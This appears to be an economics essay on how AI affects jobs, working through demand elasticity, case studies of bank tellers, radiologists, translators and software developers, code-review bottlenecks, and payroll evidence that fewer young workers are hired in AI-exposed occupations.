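The projected losers are mainly people who chose office and administrative jobs because they were good at processing information. Once AI does that work, they lose their advantage, move to their next-best occupation and earn less. Colleagues who are better at dealing with customers or coordinating work stay and earn more, because they can spend more time on what they do well. The largest gains go to people who enter these jobs after avoiding them because they were bad at the tasks AI now does.

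Average pay in the most exposed occupations rises in this projection largely because different people end up working in them. An occupation's average pay can therefore rise even as many of its former workers become worse off. The same might be true of accounting clerks, since the figures for 1980 and 2018 compare different groups of workers.

Freund and Mann hold the price of each occupation's output fixed to isolate the effect of changing tasks. But if AI made office services much cheaper and demand hardly grew, the people who stayed could be worse off too.

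### How to tell a redrawn job from a disappearing one

Employment figures by occupation can't show whether firms are redrawing a job or eliminating it. If senior lawyers use AI to review documents they used to send to junior colleagues, their firm might add document review to its adverts for senior lawyers and stop advertising junior posts. Under Wang and colleagues' method, the first change would count as redesign and the second as a shift in hiring, although both result from the same decision.

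In that case, the senior job takes in more tasks. Gans predicts that automation will instead split a job if the machine has standard interfaces, because different people can then do the remaining work.

Firms may also redraw jobs a great deal for little benefit. If the way tasks are split between two jobs already keeps costs close to their minimum, changing the split slightly hardly affects costs. A small improvement in AI can therefore lead firms to move tasks between workers without saving much. In that case, a large number of rewritten job adverts would be weak evidence that AI had made firms more productive.

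If firms are redrawing a job, we would expect them to keep advertising it with different tasks, and many of the people who already do it to stay. If the job is disappearing, we would expect adverts to become scarce, firms to stop replacing people who leave, and any tasks that still need a person to appear in adverts for other jobs. Employment among young workers in occupations exposed to AI could fall in either case, because firms may have closed junior roles or begun to require more experience for them.

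Higher pay combined with lower employment is also ambiguous, as it was for the accounting clerks. If the job has become more demanding, employers should have trouble finding qualified people, and vacancies should stay open longer. If employers need less of the work, they should post few vacancies.

Separating these cases requires data on both tasks and workers. Job adverts describe the work firms want from new recruits but contain little about existing staff, while payroll records list staff but usually not their tasks. In an earlier version of his paper, Gans showed that estimates of AI's effect on pay can be too high or too low if researchers assume that jobs keep the same tasks. The error depends on how firms divide up the work after they adopt AI. To measure this, researchers would need to follow the same workers within firms and record who did each task before and after adoption.

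## Whether cheaper work creates enough new demand

Dario Amodei said in May 2026 that once AI automates 90 per cent of a job, "everyone does the 10% of the job". He said this tenth then "kind of expands to be 100% of what people do" and makes them about ten times as productive (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*). For everyone to stay employed, customers have to buy about ten times as much. A law firm whose 100 lawyers each handle 20 cases a year would need 20,000 cases a year instead of 2,000 to keep them all employed.

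Output per lawyer rises tenfold only if the remaining tasks used to take a tenth of the lawyers' time and AI's work needs no checking. If checking takes another tenth of their old hours, output per lawyer rises fivefold. Lawyers may also use some of the freed time to do better work on each case, which is the focus effect. They would then need fewer extra cases to stay employed, provided clients pay for the improvement.

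### How much more do customers have to buy?

*Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Bessen, 2019) gives the simplest model. In it, labour is the only cost, and competition makes firms pass every saving on to customers. If output per worker rises by a factor of A, the price falls to 1/A of what it was. With a constant elasticity of demand, e, customers then buy Aᵉ times as much. Each worker produces A times as much, so employment changes by a factor of Aᵉ/A, or Aᵉ⁻¹.

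| Elasticity of demand | Sales when output per worker rises tenfold | Workers needed for every 100 before |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as high | 32 |
| 1 | 10 times as high | 100 |
| 1.5 | 32 times as high | 316 |

At an elasticity of 1, customers spend the same total as before, which pays the same number of workers. Employment grows only if the lower price leads customers to spend more in total. If they spend less, they have money left for other things, which may create jobs elsewhere but doesn't help the lawyers.

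Amodei connected his remark to the Jevons paradox, named after the nineteenth-century British economist William Stanley Jevons. As steam engines became more efficient, they needed less coal for the same work, yet total coal consumption rose because steam power became cheaper and people used more of it. Torsten Slok, an economist at the investment firm Apollo, makes the same argument about labour. If AI makes lawyers more productive, legal services get cheaper, and people may buy so many more of them that firms need more lawyers.

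The paradox occurs only when the elasticity is above 1, which it may not be. Bessen notes that paralegal employment rose as software for searching legal documents spread, which is consistent with elastic demand. Even if demand is elastic, Lichtenberg points out, the gains may go to senior lawyers rather than first-year ones.

### Demand can run out

Weaving shows how large the effect can be. During the nineteenth century, machines took over 98 per cent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, a larger share than in Amodei's example, yet the number of weaving jobs grew, according to the World Economic Forum (2016). Bessen found that output per worker in American cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold over the century, while consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold. Lower prices were only part of the reason, because the population was also growing and getting richer.

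American mills weaving cotton and synthetic cloth employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 but only 16,000 in 2011. In the primary steel industry, the number fell from over 500,000 to 100,000. Imports explain some of the losses, but Bessen attributes most of the decline in manufacturing jobs since the 1950s to technology and changing demand.

He attributes this to people valuing different uses of a product differently. They will buy a first set of clothes even when cloth is expensive, but curtains only when it is cheap. While the price is high, each cut makes many new uses affordable. Once people have most of the cloth they want, further cuts add little demand.

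| Product | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Motor vehicles | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

Bessen calls these estimates very rough, though his model closely matches employment in the three industries over long periods. The estimates imply that a job can grow for years and then shrink even if technology improves at a steady pace. If output per worker doubles four times, and the elasticity is 2 during the first doubling, then 1, 0.5 and 0.1, an occupation of 100 people would grow to 200, stay there, fall to 141 and end at 76.

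Like lower prices, more variety can raise demand. The economics blog Noahpinion suggests that more productive carmakers also sold more cars because they could offer more models. AI might similarly let an architect offer a client six designs instead of two. Demand then takes longer to level off, but clients eventually stop wanting more designs too.

### When the saving doesn't reach the customer

The assumption that labour is the only cost matters even more than the elasticity. If lawyers' pay is half the cost of a $100 case and the other half doesn't change, a tenfold rise in their productivity lowers the cost to $55 instead of $10. The price also falls only to $55 if pay is the whole cost but firms keep half of the saving as profit. The table assumes an elasticity of 1.5, at which employment more than tripled under the simple rule.

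| Assumption | New price, if the old one was $100 | Sales | Workers needed for every 100 before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay is the only cost, and customers get the whole saving | $10 | 32 times as high | 316 |
| Pay is half of the cost, or firms keep half of the saving | $55 | 2.5 times as high | 25 |
| Both | $77.50 | 1.5 times as high | 15 |

In the middle row, firms would need an elasticity of about 3.9 to keep all their lawyers. An elasticity above 1 is therefore not enough when the workers' pay is only part of the price. The example leaves out the price of the AI itself, which raises the required elasticity further.

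Amodei said that companies can do the same with fewer resources, leading to layoffs, or do more with the same resources, which "requires creativity". But a law firm that wants to do more also needs clients to buy the extra work. Firms have more freedom to choose when the work is for their own use, such as internal reports, because managers can order more of it without finding buyers.

Demand may also grow too slowly to prevent early job losses. In Bessen's model, faster technical progress creates jobs faster if demand is elastic enough. Amodei worried that AI is moving so much faster than earlier technologies that it could cause serious disruption. Both can be right, since customers take time to find new uses for a cheaper service. At an elasticity of 1.5, the law firm in the simplest case would eventually need 316 lawyers for every 100 it had, but if clients only tripled their orders in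 the first two years, it would have work for only 30 at that point.

The rule also assumes that people do part of the extra work. In January 2026, Amodei called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" (Fortune, 2026). If it becomes one, customers could buy a hundred times as much legal work without anyone hiring a lawyer. Bessen accepts that demand no longer affects employment in an occupation once machines do all of its work.

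### Bank tellers

Cash machines are a common example of automation that didn't destroy jobs. Between 1980 and 2007, the number of cash machines in the United States rose from about 19,000 to 415,000, and the number of bank branches rose from 39,000 to 79,000, according to the Federal Reserve's *Households' Access to and Use of Electronic Banking, 1989-2007*. Bessen argues that cash machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. His evidence, as summarised in MIT IDE (2016), is that from 1988 to 2004 the average branch lost over a third of its tellers, while the number of branches in cities grew by over 40 per cent. Tellers also began to sell credit cards, loans and investments.

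These figures don't quite show that new branches made up for the loss. If each branch has a third fewer tellers, banks need 50 per cent more branches to employ the same number.

It is also unclear how many of the branches opened because of cash machines. *Recent Trends in the Number and Size of Bank Branches* (Hannan and Hanweck, 2008) found that commercial banks had 39 per cent more branches in 2006 than in 1988. But many of these replaced branches of savings associations, another kind of deposit-taking institution, and commercial banks and savings associations together had only 12 per cent more. Over roughly the same period, the population grew by 21 per cent and real disposable income by nearly 66 per cent. Branches were also more numerous where states restricted them less. However, staff per branch fell most where branches multiplied fastest, which fits Bessen's account.

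The number of tellers later fell by about 10%, from 607,960 in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2007* to 544,150 in its *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2011*.

| Date | Tellers in the United States |
|---|---|
| 1980 | About 500,000 |
| May 2007 | 607,960 |
| May 2011 | 544,150 |
| May 2020 | 423,570 |
| 2025 | 339,200 |
| 2035 (official projection) | 294,500 |

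The 1980 figure comes from Bessen's research and may not be fully comparable with the others. The fall after 2007 began during the financial crisis, before most people banked by phone, but it continued long after the economy recovered.

Schickling (2026), in *Vanguard Chief Economist*, attributes the difference to what each technology replaced. Cash machines automated one of the teller's tasks, whereas mobile banking made most trips to the bank unnecessary. The share of customers who banked mainly at branches fell from 36 per cent in 2007 to 9 per cent in 2025. A law passed in 2000 helped by giving electronic signatures the same legal standing as handwritten ones.

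Bessen's rule works badly here because it assumes that no close substitute is getting much cheaper or better. Making branches cheaper to run attracts few customers if people can pay in cheques from home. Technology was not the only influence, however. *The Decline of Bank Branching* (Narayanan, Ratnadiwakara and Strahan, 2025) found that banks both opened and closed branches more often where deposits were less valuable to them. In those places, more households used digital banking and moved their money in search of better interest rates.

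Growing demand for branches probably explains most of the stability in teller employment until 2007, though it is uncertain how much of that demand cash machines created. Digital banking is a clearer cause of the later decline, as customers' habits and the locations of branch closures both suggest.

Schickling thinks AI is still in its cash-machine phase. That may be true, but the next phase was hard to predict from tellers' employment. In 2010 there were 560,000 tellers, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics expected slightly more by 2020, even though it mentioned online and mobile banking as a reason for demand to fall. The number in May 2020 was about a quarter lower than expected.

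Firms can keep hiring in an occupation that is shrinking. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects employment of bank tellers to fall by 13 per cent between 2025 and 2035, but still projects about 26,800 openings a year, all to replace people who leave.

### Radiologists

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would obviously outperform them within five years. Noahpinion lists this among the forecasts that proved wrong. Ten years later, hospitals still employ radiologists, even though the US Food and Drug Administration has approved more than 870 AI tools for radiology, by Imas's count. Approval doesn't show how many hospitals use a tool or how much time it saves them.

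The best explanation for why the job survives is that radiologists do more than read images, the task Hinton's forecast was about. They also advise other doctors, deal with unusual cases and take responsibility for the diagnosis. The effect of these other tasks is hard to separate from the effect of regulation, because the law may require a doctor to do some of them. We would learn more from a country that let AI report on routine scans without a doctor.

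How many radiologists a hospital needs depends partly on demand for scans. Suppose radiologists spend half their time reading images and AI halves that time. Each then saves a quarter of the working week, and the hospital needs a third more scans to keep everyone busy. An ageing population may need those scans anyway. Lower costs may increase demand less than in other markets, because insurers or governments usually pay and doctors decide who needs a scan. Faster results could matter more if doctors order scans they would previously have skipped because of the wait.

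We can be fairly confident that the tasks left to radiologists have kept them in work, but much less confident that cheaper scans have created demand for more radiologists. A hospital might also divide the work differently. Gans describes an arrangement in which a senior clinician advises other doctors while a separate specialist monitors the AI. Demand for scans could then grow without the hospital needing more radiologists.

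### Translators

Translation is a harder test because its input and output are both text, which language models handle very well. Yet according to Noahpinion, about as many people worked as translators in September 2026 as in 2022. If AI had tripled each translator's output, stable employment would mean that customers were buying three times as much translation from human translators.

Other explanations are less encouraging. Many translators are freelancers, who can stay in the occupation while working fewer hours for lower fees. American statistics also combine translators with interpreters, who translate speech, so growth in interpreting could hide a fall in written translation.

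Demand for translation may also be very elastic without translators gaining much from it. People now translate web pages, emails and menus that nobody would have paid a professional to translate. As with mobile banking, customers can skip the worker. Translators keep the work where a mistake is expensive, such as contracts, or where style matters, such as novels. Some official documents also need a certified translation, so regulation protects part of the market.

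The stable headcount is good evidence that the occupation has not suddenly disappeared, but we can't tell from it which of these explanations is right. Data on fees and hours would help more than another count of translators.

### Software developers

Demand for software has a better chance of growing, because firms want many programs they can't afford. Noahpinion reports that developers have become a larger share of total employment even as coding agents have spread. It also quotes an estimate in *The Economist* that engineers, developers, mathematicians and data scientists together have gained about 730,000 more jobs than expected from earlier trends.

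Some of these people are building AI or connecting it to other products. Their jobs, most clearly those of engineers at AI developers, come from the investment boom in AI and would exist even if AI had not made programming any cheaper. If investors lost interest in AI, employment could fall without any change in how customers respond to the price of software.

The estimated effect of AI on hiring also depends on the starting date. Software firms hired heavily during the pandemic, and hiring peaked in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. Interest rates were rising that year, which made firms less willing to pay for projects that would earn money only much later. Measuring the fall in job adverts from the peak will therefore overstate AI's effect, while measuring from before the pandemic can hide a real one. Block, a payments company, more than tripled its workforce during the pandemic and then cut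 4,000 jobs in February 2026. Its founder attributed the cuts to AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor point to the earlier hiring and to financial pressure.

Rising employment doesn't show that the elasticity is high enough either. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a Federal Reserve estimate that AI slowed employment growth by about 3 percentage points a year. Suppose AI raised output per developer by 10 per cent a year, an invented figure. AI would then have raised sales by only about 7 per cent a year, and employment would have grown only because demand was also rising for other reasons. Under the simple rule, the elasticity would be about 0.7.

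Growing demand therefore seems to explain why there are more developers, and firms seem to need them to meet that demand because AI still does some tasks badly. Regulation plays little part. It is fairly clear that demand has grown, but not that cheaper programming is the main reason. Customers may also need several more years to respond, so the effect could still turn positive.

### What estimate would settle it

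Employment in any occupation stays the same if the price elasticity of demand equals the logarithm of the ratio of new to old output per worker, divided by the logarithm of the ratio of old to new price. Suppose AI doubles accountants' output, their pay is 60 per cent of the cost of an audit, and firms pass on 80 per cent of the saving to clients. The cost falls by 30 per cent and the price by 24 per cent. Accountants' employment then doesn't fall only if the elasticity is at least about 2.5.

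With a margin of error of 0.3 either way, an estimate of 1.5 would predict fewer accountants, even though it is well above 1, and an estimate of 3 would predict more. With a margin of 1, an estimate of 2.5 would be consistent with either outcome.

To get such an estimate, economists need a fall in price that wasn't caused by a change in demand. They can't just compare prices and sales over time, because a recession can lower both. A better test would compare similar regions where firms got the same AI tool at different times, and follow them for several years so that customers had time to respond.

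The estimate also has to cover the whole market. An accounting firm that halves its fees may triple its sales by taking clients from its rivals. It would hire more accountants, and an elasticity calculated from its sales alone would be very high, even if the total number of audits sold in the country did not rise.

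## What happens to the time AI saves in software teams

Firms can sell more software only if they finish more of it, and writing the code is one of several steps. A developer usually groups changes into a pull request, which colleagues check in a code review. The developer then makes corrections, the team merges the changes into the main program, and customers get them in the next release. AI has sped up writing code far more than the later steps. Software teams therefore provide the best evidence so far on pass-through, the share of a gain on one task that reaches finished output, prices or employment.

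### How a fivefold speed-up can save 24 per cent

Suppose a project takes 100 hours: 30 for coding, 15 for review and 55 for everything else, such as deciding what to build, testing and meetings. If AI makes coding five times faster, coding takes 6 hours and the whole project takes 76, a fall of 24 per cent. Thirty hours for coding is realistic, since Dubach cites an estimate by the consultancy Bain that writing and testing code takes about 25 to 35 per cent of the development cycle.

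The saving shrinks if there is more code to check, or if AI's code is harder to check.

| | Coding | Review | Everything else | Total | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 30 hours | 15 hours | 55 hours | 100 hours | – |
| Coding is five times faster | 6 | 15 | 55 | 76 | 24% |
| Review also takes half as long again | 6 | 22.5 | 55 | 83.5 | 16.5% |
| Review also takes twice as long | 6 | 30 | 55 | 91 | 9% |

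If review took 39 hours, the team would save nothing.

### How much more code, and how much more software?

Comparing developers who use AI with those who don't overstates how much AI raises their output. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites data from the analytics company GitClear in which daily AI users produced about four times as much raw output as non-users, but only about 12 per cent more than they had produced a year earlier. Strong developers seem to have been more likely to take up AI.

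*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) gets around this by using the dates when firms adopted AI. Its data come from Jellyfish, a company whose software tracks the work of engineering teams. The August 2026 version covers about 300 million work events, such as code changes, completed tasks and calendar entries, at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026.

Suppose two firms each submit 100 pull requests a week. One adopts AI in March and the other in September. Over the summer, the first submits 125 a week and the second 105. Because the second firm gained five without AI, Chen and Stratton's method would attribute only 20 of the first firm's extra 25 to AI. They make this kind of comparison across all the firms and dates. It works only if the firms' output would have followed similar trends without AI. They think this is plausible because security checks, legal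 approval and trials delay adoption much longer at some firms than at others, for reasons unrelated to growth. A firm that bought AI as part of a wider reorganisation could still distort the result.

They looked separately at assistants, which suggest code as the developer types or answer questions in a chat, and agents, which can carry out longer tasks largely on their own.

| Change after a firm adopted AI | Assistants | Agents |
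|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% | +30% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% | +23% |
| Tasks and whole projects finished | No significant change | No significant change |

Among the figures for assistants, only the rise in commits was statistically significant. Chen and Stratton measured finished output by counting the tasks and projects that teams had marked as complete in work-tracking programs such as Jira. With agents, they could rule out a rise of more than 12 per cent. Because a simple count would miss a shift to larger tasks, they also predicted how long each task would take an engineer, and found that the average predicted time didn't change.

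The November revision of the paper uses data up to August 2026 and a sample of 655 firms. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) reports that, in this version, pull requests rose by 35.7 per cent after firms adopted agents. Finished tasks rose by 13.7 per cent, a result on the border of statistical significance. The August version had narrowly ruled out an increase in finished tasks that large. Better agents or the change in the sample could explain the difference.

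*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) also finds that gains shrink before software reaches customers. The study followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier. Developers who had adopted every generation of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. Their commits rose by 180 per cent and their pull requests by about 150 per cent, but the number of projects they worked on rose by only 50 per cent and their releases by 30 per cent.

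Demirer and colleagues also examined four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, sharply in some marketplaces. But total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by downloads or ratings, has not risen in any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. The data don't cover software that firms build for themselves or sell to other large firms, where a buyer has often asked for the product before anyone writes it.

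*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest increase in output inside a single firm. The study followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company, where the chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

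AI may not have caused all of that. When He et al. compared developers with coworkers in the same month, AI use accounted for an increase of about 1.5 times. The rest of the increase reached everyone at once in early 2026, perhaps because of better models. Two other statistical methods gave much smaller effects. The order itself changed little. Developers submitted about 12 per cent more when they started using AI, and more still as they used it more heavily. They don't seem to have met the target by cutting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

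These results conflict less than they appear to. Chen and Stratton average over everyone at a firm that has bought a tool, including people who hardly use it, while Demirer and colleagues follow people who have started using one. Many public GitHub projects also have a single author, who needs nobody's approval to add code. And although pull requests doubled at one firm, its output of finished products, which He and colleagues did not measure, may have risen only a little.

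### Why review slows down

Chen and Stratton found that after firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes. In the November figures that Woodruff reports, the time from submitting a pull request to approval rose by 56 per cent. The wait for a reviewer and the review itself each lengthened by nearly 60 per cent.

Their model explains this by treating code as an intermediate product that counts as output only after someone has checked it. AI lets developers write more code, but it can also lower the quality of what they submit. If a team submits 23 per cent more pull requests and each takes a hypothetical 20 per cent longer to check, the team needs 48 per cent more review time. Without that extra time, it would finish fewer changes than before, even if it wrote them faster.

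Firms respond by moving people from coding to review. Chen and Stratton estimate in the November version that labour spent on coding fell by 22.7 per cent and labour spent on review rose by 43.4 per cent. In the project with 30 hours of coding and 15 of review, coding would fall by about 7 hours and review would rise by 6.5.

Delays can grow much faster than the workload. In a standard model of queues, if a reviewer can check ten pull requests a day and eight arrive at random times, each takes half a day on average to be approved, including the wait. At nine a day the average is one day, and at 9.5 it is two. *Queue & AI* (2026) adds that AI makes the typical task quicker but leaves a few that take very long, such as tracing an error in code that looks correct. One of these can hold up everything behind it, and mistakes that reviewers miss create repair work later.

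At the firm with the doubling target, human review became less thorough instead. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. People reviewed 68 per cent of pull requests, down from 89 per cent, while AI reviewed 84 per cent, up from 19 per cent. The share that received a written comment from a person fell from 39 to 21 per cent. The target probably contributed, because it rewarded merging changes regardless of how carefully anyone had read them.

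Despite this, the share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise. This is reassuring about serious mistakes that people notice quickly, but teams rarely undo code that works but is hard to maintain. In Chen and Stratton's larger sample, bug reports per developer did not change significantly either. Woodruff points out that they had no data on outages, which can cost a firm far more than a typical bug.

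### Where the hours and the jobs went

In theory, developers could spend the saved time planning products or talking to customers, which is part of the deciding and delivering that Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep doing. There was little sign of this with the earlier tools. *Does AI Assistance Mean Engineers Are Doing Less Coding Work?*, a post by Chen and Stratton for Jellyfish, classified about 17 million tasks at 500 firms. After firms adopted assistants, the share of developers' tasks exposed to AI rose by one percentage point, from 54 per cent. Developers mostly got more coding to do. With agents, more of the time seems to go into review.

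Other uses of the time are harder to see in a count of finished features. Jellyfish suggests that teams may be testing more thoroughly or repairing old code. Berkeley researchers cited in Scientific American noted that engineers can also end up helping co-workers finish programs those co-workers had started with AI. Developers at the firm with the doubling target were active on about one more day a month, and the share of their activity outside normal hours rose from 7 to 11 per cent.

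Chen and Stratton found no significant effect on employment. In the August version, they could rule out falls of more than 2.9 per cent in total staff and 13.8 per cent in the number of engineers after firms adopted agents. But if engineers are a fifth of a firm's staff, losing a tenth of them lowers total employment by only 2 per cent, and neither measure would reliably detect the loss. The results are therefore strong evidence that agents did not cause mass layoffs at these firms up to March 2026, but weak evidence that no engineering jobs were lost.

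Firms kept their engineers partly because writing code faster did little to reduce the total work. If developers spend the saved hours checking the code, the firm has few hours to cut.

### Will AI review remove the bottleneck?

Demirer and colleagues estimate how well extra AI output can make up for scarce human effort at the next stage. Their elasticity of substitution is 0.25, where zero would mean the two are useful only in fixed proportions. In a simple version of their model, with one later stage and equal weight on code and human effort, doubling the code raises output by 21 per cent, and unlimited code raises it by only 26 per cent. This limit no longer applies if AI can also do the later stage.

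AI already does some of the code review. Osmani reports that GitHub's Copilot has carried out more than 60 million reviews, a tenfold increase in less than a year, and that more than one in five reviews on GitHub involves an agent. The firm with the doubling target merged about three times as many changes, partly by letting AI check them.

Although 79 per cent of firms in the November version of Chen and Stratton's paper had AI review tools, people still did most of the reviewing. One reason may be that reviewers need to know the code. People already familiar with it did 83 per cent of reviews, so a firm can't fix a shortage of reviewers just by hiring more.

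People get to know code largely by writing it. If AI writes most of it, fewer developers may understand it well enough to check it. *Scientific American* raises a similar concern about junior developers who rely on AI too much. Writing and reviewing would then be a strong bundle, in Garicano's sense, and firms would be splitting it without seeing all that they lose. AI that could explain a large program clearly would reduce the problem, even if a person still made the final decision.

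According to Woodruff, Chen and Stratton's simulations show software output rising by 58 per cent by 2031 and then levelling off if review continues at its current pace. If review speeds up as fast as coding, output rises by 341 per cent. The second figure is more an upper scenario than a forecast, because other steps would probably become bottlenecks first. In the 100-hour project, if coding took 6 hours and review took none, the other 55 hours would remain, so the total saving would be 39 per cent.

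Something like this seems to be happening at Anthropic. Fiona Fung, an engineering director for the company's coding agent, said in June 2026 that verification, review and security now slowed her team, while writing code and tests rarely did any more, according to O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck*.

The review bottleneck will probably ease, since firms have a strong incentive to remove it and AI can already do part of the work. It's less likely that the output of finished software will then grow as fast as the amount of code. Faster review would free some of the hours developers now spend checking code. Whether firms then cut jobs would depend on how much more software customers want and how much of the remaining work AI could do.

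### What to measure over the next year

The most useful figure would be the growth in finished tasks divided by the growth in pull requests. In Chen and Stratton's November version, it is 13.7 divided by 35.7, or about 38 per cent. If the bottleneck is easing, this ratio should rise while the time to approval falls. If the ratio stays near 38 per cent as coding agents improve, something other than the quality of the agents is limiting output.

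Approval times alone could mislead, because they also fall when firms approve changes that nobody has read. Researchers would also need to count outages and repairs over the following months, and separate code that a person checked from code that only AI checked. They could also repeat Chen and Stratton's comparison using the dates when firms adopted AI review, rather than the dates when they adopted coding tools. That would show whether AI review raises finished output or only moves the queue from review to testing.

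Researchers would have to track both engineering hours and finished output at the same firms to learn how the time AI saves affects jobs. Suppose finished output per engineer rises by 30 per cent. If a firm still has the same number of engineers, it has used the saved time to produce more software. If it has a quarter fewer engineers, it is producing about as much as before.

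## What payroll and register data show about exposed occupations

Chen and Stratton's records cover engineering teams at several hundred firms. To see whether AI has affected employment more widely, economists use data from payroll companies and from the job registers that some governments keep. These data show how old workers are, what jobs they do and when they were hired, but almost nothing about what they produce.

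The most discussed study of this kind is *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025). Miners once carried canaries underground because gas affected the birds first, and the title suggests that young workers may be the first affected by AI. A revision in August 2026 extended the data to June of that year.

### How a 19 per cent gap arises

The data come from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with over 26 million American workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed only firms that were in the data every month from January 2021, which gave them between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month. They divided occupations into fifths by exposure, using the 2023 scores from Eloundou and colleagues.

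Total employment at these firms rose by about 6 per cent between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Growth may have slowed a little in the exposed occupations, but the payrolls show no widespread loss of jobs.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment in the two most exposed fifths was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (89 rather than 110, from a starting level of 100).

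| Occupations | Share of workers aged 22 to 25 in November 2022 | Change by June 2026 | Effect on the age group's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two most exposed fifths | 57% | −11% | −6 points |
| Other three fifths | 43% | +10% | +4 points |
| All | 100% | −2% | −2 points |

The gap is much larger than the fall in young people's employment, which was 2 per cent. Part of the gap may come from young people choosing different work. If a graduate who would have become a programmer takes a less exposed job instead, the exposed group loses a worker and the comparison group gains one, so the gap widens even though she is employed.

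Experienced workers had no comparable gap. In the two most exposed fifths of occupations, employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10 per cent.

The gap for young workers was 15 per cent in July 2025 and has widened since. Earlier versions of the paper reported main results of 13 and then 16 per cent, but those figures came from a statistical model that adjusted for changes at each firm, so they are not comparable with the 19 per cent.

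### Firms hired fewer beginners

Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute the gap to hiring rather than layoffs. Since 2022, both hiring and departures have become rarer at every age, but a difference in hiring rates has opened between the most and least exposed occupations. Layoffs would have made departures more common. Instead, young people in the most exposed occupations became less likely to leave their jobs, and their departure rate fell at least as much as in the least exposed ones.

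An age group this narrow shrinks quickly when hiring slows. Suppose a firm employs 100 people aged 22 to 25. Each year 25 of them turn 26 and another 15 leave, so the firm needs to hire 40 people in that age range to keep the number steady. If it hires only 35, the group shrinks to 97 even if departures fall to 13 and the firm lays nobody off.

The decline was also concentrated in occupations where people delegate tasks to AI. Anthropic classifies conversations with Claude by whether the user delegates a task or collaborates on it with the model. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treated delegation as a sign that AI replaces labour in an occupation and collaboration as a sign that it complements labour, then estimated how each was related to employment growth.

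Occupations with much more delegation than average (one standard deviation) had about 10 per cent lower employment growth among workers aged 22 to 25. The difference was about 4 per cent at ages 26 to 30 and close to zero for most older groups. More collaboration was associated with about 2 per cent higher growth at ages 41 to 49 and had no clear link with employment among young workers.

This age pattern is the paper's most direct evidence that AI is involved, because higher interest rates would not obviously hurt young workers more in occupations where people delegate tasks to Claude. But tasks that are easy to delegate to AI may also be easy to send abroad or do without. The link with delegation also appeared in newer usage data, while the results for collaboration were mixed.

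Pay diverged much less than employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that average base pay followed similar trends in more and less exposed occupations, for workers of all ages. Averages can mislead, because a firm that stops hiring beginners is left with longer-serving, better-paid staff. So they also looked at new recruits, and found no obvious link between exposure and the growth of starting pay among the young. Among people who stayed at the same firm, pay grew somewhat more slowly in exposed jobs, but this was also true of older workers.

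Base pay excludes bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs. Employers also rarely cut salaries, so a fall in demand may reduce hiring well before it reduces pay. Autor and Thompson's work suggests another possibility, that AI removes both expert and inexpert tasks and the effects on pay cancel out.

### What beginners know and what experience adds

Brynjolfsson and colleagues propose that AI replaces codified knowledge and complements tacit knowledge. Codified knowledge is written down and taught in courses, such as the rules of contract law. Tacit knowledge comes from practice, such as knowing which clause a particular client will refuse to sign. Language models learn from text, which covers the rules but not that client's preferences. A new graduate brings mostly codified knowledge, which AI now supplies cheaply. An experienced lawyer can use AI to do the textbook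 part of her work faster and add her own judgement.

To test this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues scored each occupation on codified and tacit knowledge. They based the codified score on the formal education a job requires and on subjects such as mathematics and law. For the tacit score, they used required work experience, on-the-job training and activities such as coaching people or resolving conflicts. Employment of beginners grew more slowly in occupations with high codified scores, and employment of mid-career and senior workers grew faster in those with high tacit scores.

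Neither score measures AI, so the test shows only that employment changed as the explanation predicts. The result for beginners also loses statistical significance once the comparison accounts for how many workers in each occupation have degrees, so it could reflect a bad period for graduate jobs rather than AI. The result for experienced workers remains significant after the same adjustment, but it too could have causes other than AI.

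### Who will train the next experts?

If the explanation is right, firms may be saving money now by training fewer of the experts they will need later. The routine work beginners do has usually covered part of the cost of training them. Suppose a junior analyst costs $70,000 a year and does routine work worth $60,000 while she learns, so training her costs the firm $10,000 a year. If AI can do the same work for $5,000, her work saves the firm only $5,000, and the cost of training her rises to $65,000.

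A firm might recover the cost of training a beginner once she is experienced, but a competitor could hire her first. Each firm therefore has a reason to let others do the training, even if all of them would be better off with more trained people. Garicano calls this "the AI Becker problem", after Gary Becker, the economist who analysed who pays for training. Beginners could solve it by accepting lower pay in return for training, but the ADP data on starting salaries show no clear sign of that.

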